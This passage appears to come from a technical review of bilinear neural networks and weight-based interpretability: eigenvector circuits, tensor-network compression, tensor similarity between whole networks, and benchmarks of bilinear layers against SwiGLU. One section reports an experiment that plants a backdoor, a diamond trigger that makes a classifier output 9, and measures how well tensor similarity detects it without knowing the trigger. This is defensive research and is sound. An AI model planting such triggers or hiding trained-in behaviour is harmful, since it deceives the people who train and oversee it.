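Pearce and colleagues accept that their method relies on SAEs in deep models, but reply that the rest of the analysis does not depend on a dataset. Other ways of finding circuits approximate a layer with gradients at particular inputs, or train a transcoder to imitate it, and either approximation may fail on unfamiliar inputs. The bilinear tensor gives the exact interaction between two features for any input. This is an advantage for analyzing the connections between features, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the features themselves.

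They also suggest that researchers could prove limits on what a circuit leaves out. If a circuit keeps the k largest eigenvalues in absolute value, the omitted terms can change the output by at most

|λ_{k+1}| |x|²,

where λ_{k+1} is the largest omitted eigenvalue. The bound holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. It may also be far too loose to be useful, since it assumes that x points entirely along the worst omitted direction. They did not calculate it for the negation circuit.

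In a shallow model, one can avoid SAEs by using unembedding vectors, as Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did in their one-layer story model. For "swim", one positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which are followed by a verb, and to descriptions of getting dressed, where "swim" begins "swimsuit".

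The strongest negative eigenvector responded to words related to swimming, which seems backwards. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg saw the same pattern for other output words. They suggest that attention already makes "swim" more likely after such words, and that the feed-forward layer cancels this crude prediction in favour of a more precise one. If so, the feed-forward layer's weights alone aren't enough to tell whether the whole model favours a word. The researchers didn't use an SAE, but they still needed text to work out what each eigenvector meant.

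Pearce and colleagues propose, but did not try, dictionary learning on the tensor. In deeper models, this could find features in the weights themselves and separate features that the eigenvectors blend. It would search for directions in which the tensor has few large interactions, instead of taking features from activations and looking up their interactions. But the weights contain no information about which inputs occur, so a direction that makes the tensor look simple might never matter in practice.

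*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* replaces the SAE with an autoencoder whose features are quadratic functions of the activations, so researchers can analyse what a feature responds to without running inputs through it. The autoencoder still learns from activations, so finding the features still requires data.

### Later work on circuits

Few researchers have followed up on the negation circuit. In August 2026, the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* still cited Pearce and colleagues for discovering circuits from a bilinear tensor. According to the survey, a practical obstacle is that language models in use have gated layers with a nonlinearity, so a suitable model is seldom available ready-made.

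Riggs (2026) trained larger bilinear language models, with about 500 million parameters, for *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Some have bilinear attention as well as bilinear feed-forward layers. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the product of two attention patterns, which makes attention a polynomial too. Riggs released the models and began looking for circuits in them, but interpreting even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small remains unsolved. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analysed a two-layer language model with bilinear attention from its weights, without data or SAEs, but they compared versions of the model and did not explain individual circuits.

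Other current work has gone back to simpler tasks. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal from spring 2026, describes artificial languages whose rules the researchers choose, so that they can check an interpretation against those rules. The first model has two bilinear attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In its language, the word after "alice" is "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and this pattern is visible in the weights that connect the embedding directly to the output.

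Four other rules link words up to eight tokens apart. For example, "big" leads to "at" if "beach" came earlier. Two of the rules are clearly visible in the weights that determine where the model attends. The other two appear there with a negative sign, but the weights that carry the information forward are also negative, so the product is positive. Reading only the first set of weights could wrongly suggest that the model avoids the relevant words.

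## Several layers at once: composition and comparing whole networks

The negation circuit sits inside one layer, but much of what a deep network computes takes several layers. A polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a whole stack of bilinear layers can be represented exactly by a single tensor, though the tensor's size makes it difficult to work with.

### How the polynomial grows with depth

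Take two bilinear layers without biases. Output a of the first layer is h_a = x^T B_a x, where B_a is a symmetric slice of that layer's tensor. If Q is the interaction matrix for some output direction of the second layer, the output along that direction is

Σ_a Σ_b Q_ab h_a h_b = Σ_a Σ_b Q_ab (x^T B_a x)(x^T B_b x).

Every term is a product of four inputs, so the weights form an array with four input axes:

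T_jklm = Σ_a Σ_b Q_ab B_ajk B_blm.

A third layer multiplies pairs of these outputs, which gives products of eight inputs. The degree doubles with each layer, so n layers give a polynomial of degree 2^n, and six layers reach degree 64. If every layer has 512 inputs and outputs, the tensor for six layers has 512^65 entries, or about 10^176. Merging products that differ only in the order of their factors still leaves about 10^86 coefficients for each output. With 2,048 hidden units per layer, the weight matrices that determine all these coefficients contain only 19 million numbers.

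Without biases, every term in the six-layer polynomial has degree exactly 64. Dooms and colleagues argue that this harms generalisation, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree. They append a constant 1 to the input, as is done to handle biases in a single layer, so that the polynomial can contain terms of every degree up to 64. They call a stack of bilinear layers built this way a χ-net.

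### Storing the tensor in pieces

A tensor network describes a large tensor as a set of small tensors joined along shared axes. Researchers draw each small tensor as a box with one wire per axis. A wire between two boxes means multiplying entries with the same index and summing over that index. Wires with a free end are the axes of the large tensor. For example, a matrix product is two boxes joined by one wire. According to the tutorial *Tensor Networks*, the tensors of deep neural networks can have more than a thousand axes, but their structure makes them practical to study.

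In the two-layer example, Q is the box at the top, and its two wires lead down to two copies of B, each with two free input wires. Each further layer adds a level to this tree. All the boxes on a level are copies of the same layer, so each layer's weights need to be stored only once. Storage therefore grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of axes grows exponentially.

The tree shape also makes calculations easier. Cutting any wire splits a tree in two, so one can rank the wire's dimensions by how much they contribute to the whole tensor. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) calls this diagonalisation and describes it as the core of many tensor-network algorithms. Finding the shortest CP decomposition of the whole tensor would be much harder. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out that finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, meaning no efficient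 general method is known, and that a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist.

### Inner products without the full tensor

The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. We can use it to compute the size of a tensor and the cosine similarity between two tensors. For two of the six-layer stacks above, the sum has about 10^176 terms, but we can use the tree to compute it one layer at a time.

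Start with the first layer of each network. For every output a of one network and every output c of the other, compute the inner product of their slices and call it G_ac. The matrix G is a Gram matrix, and it contains everything the next step needs to know about the first layers. If Q and Q′ are slices of the two second layers, the inner product of the corresponding two-layer tensors is

Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c Σ_d Q_ab Q′_cd G_ac G_bd.

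Doing this for every pair of second-layer outputs gives a new Gram matrix, which is the input to the third layer's calculation, and so on. The sum of the diagonal entries of the last Gram matrix is the inner product of the whole tensors.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues carry out each step directly on the weight matrices. A hidden unit with rows l and r in one network and a hidden unit with rows l′ and r′ in the other have the inner product

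½[(l^T G l′)(r^T G r′) + (l^T G r′)(r^T G l′)],

where G comes from the layer below and is the identity matrix for the first layer. The second product is there because swapping a unit's two rows does not change its output. With 2,048 hidden units, the largest array in the calculation has about 4.2 million entries, however many layers there are.

### A three-layer classifier for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues used Gram matrices to simplify a trained χ-net. Their main example, a network with three bilinear layers and a width of 256, classifies SVHN photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy.

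The algorithm has three steps. It first works up from the input, rewriting each layer so that the slices for different outputs are perpendicular and have length 1, and moving whatever is left over into the next layer. This does not change the function the network computes. It then works back down from the output and computes a Gram matrix for each connection between layers. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions, ranked by how much they contribute to the whole tensor. Finally, it removes the directions that contribute least.

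The algorithm removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with only a small drop. Analysing each layer separately with a singular value decomposition (SVD) would have missed this structure. The table shows the effective number of dimensions at each connection.

| Connection | SVD of separate layers | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
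| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A single layer can produce many directions that later layers hardly use, and only an analysis of the whole network can identify them.

The numbers in the last column are low partly because of the constant input. Multiplying a value by the constant passes it on, and such terms make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. These layers therefore mostly add up patterns from the image, and the third layer does most of the multiplying of one pattern by another. Without the constant, every connection has about 14 effective dimensions.

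Because the first two layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels. The leading eigenvector for each digit looked like a typical example of that digit, and the second often showed the digit's most distinctive stroke. For one test image, a 3 that looked like a 9, the largest contribution favoured 9. The classifier still chose 3 because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9.

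The same near-linearity limits what the example can show about depth. A three-layer network can multiply eight pixels together, but this one relied mainly on products of two. Going from one layer to four also raised the χ-net's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, to 86.5%, and a ReLU network's by 2.3, to 88.0%. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret.

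The algorithm would also be hard to scale up, because its memory use grows with the cube of the width. A width of 4,096 would require arrays of about 69 billion numbers. The algorithm has an error guarantee, but the condition for it gets much stricter with depth. To keep the relative error of the tensor below ε in a network of n layers, each connection may lose at most ε²/(2^(n+1) − 1) of its squared norm. For an error of 10%, that is 0.07% with three layers and 0.0001% with twelve. The guarantee covers only the tensor, not the network's accuracy. Because the directions at each connection are perpendicular, they can blend overlapping features, just as the eigenvectors of a single layer can.

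### Attention without a softmax

A whole transformer can be described as one tensor only if its attention layers are polynomials too. Softmax is not a polynomial, because its outputs stay between 0 and 1, while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit.

Elhage and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, but the result describes the model only for inputs that produce those weights. *TensorLens* (2026) similarly writes an entire ordinary transformer as a linear map, using a tensor that depends on the input. Each new text therefore needs its own tensor, whereas a polynomial model's tensor is fixed once training ends.

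Bilinear attention computes two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them. The output of one head at position i is

Σ_{j≤i} (x_i^T M₁ x_j)(x_i^T M₂ x_j) W x_j.

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two positions, M₁ and M₂ each combine a query matrix with a key matrix, and W combines the value and output matrices. Each term contains five of these vectors, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five. Restricting attention to earlier positions drops terms from the sum, and rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, make M₁ and M₂ depend on the two positions. Neither changes the degree. The products need not add up to 1, and they can be negative, so a head can subtract an earlier token's information as well as add it. In Riggs's experiments with larger models, switching to bilinear attention made training only slightly less efficient.

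Two attention layers in a row give a polynomial of degree 25. An attention layer followed by a bilinear feed-forward layer gives degree 10, and twelve such blocks give degree 10^12.

### Normalisation

Normalisation is a partial exception to the polynomial description. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, and neither the division nor the square root is a polynomial.

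In a bilinear layer, the square root in the normalisation cancels because the layer multiplies two copies of the normalised vector. For a vector x with d entries, each output is d(x^T Q x)/|x|², a ratio of two polynomials. For a given input, all the layer's outputs share the same divisor, so their relative sizes don't change. But the divisor varies between inputs, which changes the output's size relative to the residual stream it joins. In bilinear attention, the square root does not cancel because x_j appears three times.

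Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by normalising less. Dooms and colleagues divided by a single average and multiplied it into a neighbouring weight matrix after training, which left an exact polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalised only once in their language model, just before the unembedding, and divided the whole sequence by a number computed from its first token. This changes how confident the predictions are but not their ranking. Riggs's models also normalise queries and keys, and he acknowledges that this small part is not a tensor network.

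### A similarity measure for whole networks

Researchers who explain part of a network often end up with a simplified version of it, and need to know whether this version computes the same function as the original. Comparing outputs on a dataset can miss differences that appear only on unusual inputs. Comparing weights directly can show differences even when the functions are identical, because different weights can compute the same function.

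Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, the cosine similarity between the tensors of two whole networks. Like the symmetric tensor of a single layer, it is unaffected by swaps and rescalings of a hidden unit's rows. It is also unaffected by the order of the hidden units and by changes of coordinates between layers that the next layer reverses. For example, the unit for x₁x₂ has rows l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). Swapping them gives row weights whose cosine similarity with the originals is 0, but the tensor similarity is 1.

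For a single layer, the similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. For deeper networks, a similarity of 1 still proves that the two compute the same function up to scale, but a lower value doesn't prove that they differ, because the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. Symmetrising the whole tensor would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation feasible. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the matrices for x₁² and x₂² are perpendicular to the matrix for x₁x₂, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0.

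The inner product can also take account of how networks behave on random inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a Gaussian metric, which averages the product of the two networks' outputs over inputs whose coordinates are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. This needs no sampling. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, the average is

E[x^T A x · x^T B x] = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B),

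where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Expanding the left side gives averages of the form E[x_i x_j x_k x_l], which count how many ways there are to match the four indices in equal pairs. Matching i with j and k with l gives tr(A) tr(B), and each of the other two ways gives tr(AB). Since tr(A) is the average value of x^T A x, the second term on the right is the product of the average outputs, and the first is their covariance.

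In the earlier example of x₁² and x₂², tr(AB) is 0 while tr(A) and tr(B) are both 1, so the average product is 1. The average square of each function is 3, so their similarity is ⅓. Without the trace term, the similarity would be 0, even though the two outputs agree to some extent because neither is ever negative.

The recursion that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for stacked bilinear layers omits both the trace terms and the matches that cut across the tree. For deep networks, the similarity it computes is therefore not exactly the average agreement on Gaussian inputs.

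Real inputs are not Gaussian either. To see how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with how similar the networks' outputs were on inputs from that distribution. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, because many weights then had no effect on the answer.

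Language models may be closer to the exception. Real text produces only a small part of the possible inputs, so tensor similarity may largely reflect behaviour that never occurs in practice. This helps with finding a hidden behaviour whose trigger is unknown, but is less useful for judging an explanation of how a model handles ordinary text. The definition allows other metrics, including ones based on real data, but those would make the measure depend on a dataset again.

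### What the measure detects

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested whether tensor similarity can show which output has changed. They trained a one-layer SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until it had learned all ten. After a control stage with the same data, they removed 9 from the training set, which made the classifier forget it, and then added 9 back.

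The part of the tensor that produces the score for 9 had two forms, perpendicular to each other. One appeared in every stage with 9 in the training data, and the other in every stage without it, including the one after 9 was removed. This pattern was much less clear in the similarity of outputs or weights.

They then trained a second classifier from different random weights and recorded how its tensor changed when it learned 9. The first classifier's similarity to this change fell when it forgot 9 and rose again when it relearned 9. The measure can therefore detect the same change in two separately trained networks.

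The second experiment used addition modulo 113. A one-layer network quickly memorised the training examples and only later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Tensor similarity between saved checkpoints of the network separated the untrained, memorising and final stages. It also showed that the network kept changing after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100%. Over the same period, the network was adjusting the wave frequencies it used to represent numbers, which settled only near the end of training.

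In the third experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. They added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The trained classifier labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%.

Each measure's score is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period (before or after the backdoor) minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A higher score means the measure separates the two periods better.

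| What the measure compares | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices (cosine) | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for class 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity does not, and it works moderately better than comparing weight matrices. The score for class 9 is more impressive, although an investigator who did not know the target class would have to check all ten. The method also needs a checkpoint from before the attack. Harmless training changes the tensor too, so a low similarity is a reason to investigate but does not prove that there is a backdoor.

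The last experiment used a language model with two bilinear attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct periods with sharp transitions. The existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A test of how well the model had learned common word sequences also showed changes through most of training, which suggests that at least some of the later transitions are real. However, the researchers did not identify what changed at each transition. At some transitions, the layers may have divided the same computation differently, which can lower the similarity in a network with more than one layer.

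### From detecting changes to explaining them

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show how to detect changes more than how to find the components responsible. In the backdoor experiment, the measure identified class 9 but not the diamond in the upper right corner. Finding the diamond may be easy in a one-layer classifier. Subtracting the old interaction matrix for 9 from the new one gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors might show it, although the researchers did not report trying this. In a deep network, the difference is a polynomial of high degree, which has no equivalent list of eigenvectors.

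One objection is that such polynomials have too many terms for anyone to explain. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe unpublished experiments from around 2022 that ran into this problem. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He separated the effects of single words from those of pairs, triples and larger groups, and found that this worked better on models built from polynomials. But the amount of computation rose quickly with the size of the groups, and fifth-order terms were already difficult to compute, since a text of 512 tokens contains about 290 billion groups of five.

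The Gram recursion accounts for every term without listing them all when it computes the size of a tensor, the similarity between two networks or the importance of each direction between layers. This answers the objection for these calculations.

It does not solve the other problem Greenblatt found. The choice between "is" and "was" depended on many small rules, with some terms partly cancelling others, and he found no simple way to write them down. He had picked this example because it matters a lot to a model's overall performance. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that research on circuits often picks behaviors that look easy to explain instead, and so makes models look simpler than they are. Their evidence comes from small models, and they say it may not fully carry over to larger ones. But if much of language depends on many small rules like these, an exact and compact tensor network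 could still have no short explanation.

Riggs wrote in 2026 that he could not yet offer bilinear transformers as a safer alternative, because he still could not interpret one the size of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, while the deepest model in the tensor similarity experiments had two attention layers. He finds even simple tasks hard to explain, despite the extra tools the architecture provides. He still thinks bilinear models are the right place to start, because a researcher who cannot explain a task in one has little chance of explaining it in an ordinary transformer.

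## Do bilinear language models match standard ones?

Few people would use a bilinear transformer that performed much worse than a standard one, even if researchers could fully explain it. Four sets of experiments have compared bilinear feed-forward layers with SwiGLU in language models trained from scratch. Shazeer ran the first in 2020. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison as part of a broader test. Pearce and colleagues used a much smaller model, and Riggs used a larger one.

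All four measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A lower loss is better.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training text | Held equal | Bilinear loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | about 220M | C4 (web text) | parameters, steps | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Fedus and colleagues | 223M | C4 (web text) | parameters, steps | 1.798 | 1.789 |
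| Pearce and colleagues | about 30M | TinyStories | parameters, epochs | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues | about 30M | TinyStories | parameters, training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Riggs | about 500M | FineWeb (web text) | target loss | 3.0 | 3.0, after about as many batches |

Only losses in the same row are comparable, because the data and training settings differ between experiments.

### The 2020 comparison and its replication

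Shazeer used T5, a Google transformer with 12 encoder blocks and 12 decoder blocks. He trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text to fill in missing stretches. He then fine-tuned each model once on a mixture of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a question-answering test.

| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) |
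|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |

The gated layers have 2,048 hidden units and the others 3,072, which keeps the number of weights and the number of multiplications per token equal. The bilinear layer beat ReLU despite having a third fewer hidden units.

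Most of the improvement came from multiplying the two linear projections. Replacing ReLU with GELU, without a gate, made no difference by the end of training. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. It also did better than the original GLU, so adding a sigmoid to the gate made the layer worse.

The smallest differences in the table could be noise, because each final loss comes from a single run. Shazeer also did four shorter training runs of each model, and their losses had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010. The final gap of 0.003 between bilinear and ReGLU is no larger than the smallest of these, but the gap of 0.012 between bilinear and SwiGLU is probably real, since the shorter runs show a similar gap.

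The replication supports this. Fedus and colleagues found an average loss over five short runs of 2.149 for the bilinear layer, which they call LiGLU, and 2.127 for SwiGLU, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.003. By the end of full training, the gap narrowed from 0.022 to 0.009. This time ReGLU finished slightly behind the bilinear layer, with a loss of 1.803, and ReLU finished well behind, at 1.838.

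The replication was not fully independent, because Shazeer co-wrote it and the team used the same model family and related code. The team tested dozens of published changes to the transformer and found that most did not help. Those that did were often minor or came from the Google codebase the team was using. Gated layers fit both descriptions, although their wide adoption since then suggests that the benefit does not depend on that codebase.

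Scores on downstream tasks don't clearly distinguish the bilinear layer from SwiGLU. In Shazeer's experiment, the bilinear layer had the best exact-match score on SQuAD but did no better than ReLU on GLUE. Earlier T5 experiments had found standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs on these tests, so some of the differences may be noise. In the replication, the bilinear model scored 75.3 on SuperGLUE, against 76.0 for SwiGLU and 71.7 for ReLU. The ReLU score is probably low by chance, since the GELU model had the same loss and scored 75.8. In English-to-German translation, the bilinear model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 26.5, against 26.6 for ReLU and 27.0 for SwiGLU.

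These tests also date from 2021 or earlier, and the models had to be fine-tuned for each task. The tests don't measure the mathematics, programming or long multi-step work that people now expect of language models.

### Equal data or equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared three gated layers in a six-layer TinyStories model. All three had 2,048 hidden units and therefore the same number of weights. After the same number of epochs, or passes through the training data, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer epochs to reach the bilinear model's final loss. When all three trained for the same length of time, the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336, in the same order.

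The two results are consistent if SwiGLU took roughly 6% longer per step. Swish requires little arithmetic, but a GPU can lose time moving the hidden values to and from memory for each operation. A fused kernel, a program that does several operations in one pass, avoids much of this delay. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient implementation could change the equal-time result. In the T5 replication, the bilinear model ran at 3.59 steps per second and SwiGLU at 3.53, a difference of less than 2%.

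Large developers use heavily optimised code, so the equal-epoch comparison is the better guide to what they would see. It suggests that bilinear models do perform slightly worse. Pearce and colleagues found similar results at every size they tried but give figures only for this model, and modelling simple children's stories may not require much of what SwiGLU adds.

### Models with 500 million parameters

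Riggs trained four models on FineWeb, one for each combination of feed-forward layer (bilinear or SwiGLU) and attention (softmax or bilinear), and compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches than those with softmax attention.

Allowing for weaknesses in the experiment, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The range is wide for three main reasons.

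The first is parameter count. Bilinear attention has two sets of query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. As a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a published method that also computes two attention patterns, but it did far worse than softmax attention. He suspects the cause could be the model's size, the settings or a bug, so this baseline is inconclusive.

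The second is tuning. Riggs started from the code of a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 small as quickly as possible. Contestants had tuned it heavily for softmax attention at that size. In his first experiments, at about that size, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs thinks it more likely that the settings favoured the standard model than that the bilinear variants improve faster with scale. If so, the 500-million-parameter comparison is fairer only because the settings suit neither model especially well.

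The third is speed. Softmax attention ran much faster because only it had a specialised kernel. Riggs compared batches as if each took equally long, which assumes that someone could write an equally good kernel for bilinear attention.

On long texts, bilinear attention could eventually be faster. Its score for two tokens is a product of two dot products, which one can rewrite as a single dot product of longer vectors:

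(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ is the list of all products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. If each head has d dimensions, this list has d² entries. The model can keep a running sum of (k₁ ⊗ k₂)vᵀ over earlier tokens, where v is a token's value vector, and multiply it by q₁ ⊗ q₂ for each new token. It never has to compare the new token with the earlier ones individually. Softmax prevents this shortcut because it needs every score before it can turn any of them into a proportion.

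The work per token is then proportional to d³, however long the text is. With ordinary attention, it is proportional to nd for a text of n tokens. The shortcut does less work once n exceeds d², which is 16,384 tokens for heads with 128 dimensions. At a million tokens, it needs about a sixtieth of the arithmetic. But it is less expressive, because its matrix of attention scores has rank at most d², a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

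### Why a product might help

If researchers knew why gated layers do better than ReLU layers, they could judge whether bilinear layers would keep the advantage in larger models. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, proposes that gated layers do better because the squared term in their product lets them approximate smooth curves with fewer parameters.

To approximate a function of one variable x, a ReLU layer with n units can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into about n pieces of width h = 1/n and draw a straight line on each. The error on each piece is proportional to h² and to the function's second derivative. A ReGLU layer can divide the interval the same way, but each active unit multiplies two linear functions of x, so the layer can draw a parabola on each piece. A parabola can match the function's curvature as well as its slope, so its error is proportional to h³ and to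 the third derivative.

The number of parameters P is proportional to n, so the error falls as P⁻² for the ReLU layer and P⁻³ for the gated one. Doubling the size of the layer cuts the ReLU layer's error to a quarter and the gated layer's to an eighth. Queiruga proves that suitable weights exist by choosing them piece by piece, from left to right.

Queiruga then trained both kinds of layer, with up to 50 units, to reproduce the function 1/(1 + cos²(πx)). The measured exponents were −2.18 and −3.12, close to the predictions. With more inputs the advantage usually remained, but both exponents were much closer to zero. They were −0.25 and −0.39 on airfoil measurements with five inputs, and both were −0.09 on California house prices with eight. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, whose targets may not be smooth enough to benefit.

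The proof doesn't cover bilinear layers, because it uses the gate's ReLU to divide the interval into pieces and bilinear layers have no ReLU. With one input, every bilinear unit is a quadratic function of x, and so is any sum of these units. One unit and an output bias can represent any quadratic, so adding more units does not reduce the error.

A language model has far more inputs, so this limit is much less restrictive. With 768 inputs and outputs, the symmetric tensor has about 227 million distinct entries, but Shazeer's layer has only 4.7 million weights to set them. Making the layer wider therefore still lets it represent more functions. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial, which widening a layer cannot do.

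The language-model results suggest that ReLU's linear pieces matter little at this scale. ReGLU has both the pieces and the product, while the bilinear layer has only the product. In the two T5 experiments, they finished within 0.005 of each other, and each was ahead in one. Their advantage over ReLU must therefore come mostly from something that doesn't need the pieces.

Gating may help because it speeds up training. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* analyses how a training step on one example changes the output for another, in a simplified two-layer network with random initial weights. In a wide ReLU layer, a step on one example changes the output for a perpendicular example of the same length about a third (1/π) as much as the output for the example itself, because ReLU activations are never negative and any two examples have some active units in common. The second projection of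 a gated layer multiplies this effect by the dot product of the two examples, which is zero if they are perpendicular. Training on one example then disturbs others less, and gradient descent converges faster.

This explanation extends to bilinear layers, because the same calculation without an activation function gives an effect proportional to (x·x′)², which is also zero for perpendicular examples x and x′. In the paper's experiments with image and language models, gating sped up training but barely changed the gap between training loss and loss on new data. The theory supports the idea that the product itself helps, but it assumes random inputs and weights that stay close to their starting values, so it doesn't predict how large the benefit will be in a full-sized transformer.

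### Why small gaps matter at scale

None of these experiments measures how the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU changes with model size. To find out, researchers would train both at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to model size or computing power. Riggs considers it more urgent to interpret the models he already has.

Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, show why such a series is worth running. The two NVIDIA researchers compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which squares positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, in models with normalised weights and 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Each model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any token. The largest uses about 3.2 billion of its 30 billion and was trained on a trillion tokens.

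| Total parameters | Training tokens | Loss with squared ReLU | Loss with SwiGLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 88B | 1.995 | 1.986 | 0.4% |
| 4B | 215B | 1.757 | 1.749 | 0.5% |
| 7B | 310B | 1.685 | 1.673 | 0.7% |
| 14B | 560B | 1.563 for SwiGLU against 1.577 for squared ReLU | | 0.9% |
| 30B | 1,000B | 1.468 | 1.454 | 1.0% |

The advantage of SwiGLU more than doubled over this range, so a developer who tested only the smallest model could reasonably have ignored it. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% lower loss is equivalent to a 20–25% speed-up in pretraining, or 15–20% after accounting for SwiGLU running up to 5% slower.

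In the two T5 experiments, the bilinear layer's loss was 0.5% and 0.7% higher than SwiGLU's. On the curve that Loshchilov and Ginsburg drew for their models, these gaps correspond to roughly 10–15% more computing power. The conversion is rough because it depends on the data and training method. On TinyStories, for example, closing a 1.2% gap took only 6% more epochs. The bilinear gap narrowed during training in both T5 experiments, and there is no reason to assume that it grows with model size as the gap for squared ReLU did.

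The NVIDIA results are also evidence that the squared term doesn't fully explain SwiGLU's advantage. With one input, a squared ReLU layer is also piecewise quadratic, so its error can fall as P⁻³, but squared ReLU fell further behind SwiGLU as the models grew.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a differently shaped gate, MemGLU, in models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. The two had almost identical training curves when the typical size of MemGLU's output was matched to SwiGLU's. In the 9-million-parameter model, MemGLU's final loss was 0.1% lower than SwiGLU's with matching and 0.5% lower without it, so the scale of the output mattered more than the shape of the gate. Experiments this small are only weak evidence of how the gates would compare in larger models.

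The same problem could affect comparisons with bilinear layers. If the gate's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, removing Swish makes the hidden values about 1.7 times as large on average. The same initial weights and learning rate may therefore suit one layer better than the other, so a fair scaling study would tune them separately for each type of layer.

### Large products and low precision

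Another risk in large models is that a bilinear layer's output can become very large, because it grows with the square of the input. The output of a ReLU layer without biases grows only in proportion to its input.

SwiGLU already has a version of this problem, since it is nearly bilinear when its gate is large and positive. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, blame this for the extreme values and sudden jumps in the loss they saw while training models at Ant Group. The jumps appeared after about 76,000 steps in a run that used FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory and time, while a run in a 16-bit format stayed stable. Low-precision formats cover a limited range, so a few extreme values can exceed it or force a rescaling that leaves less precision for the other values.

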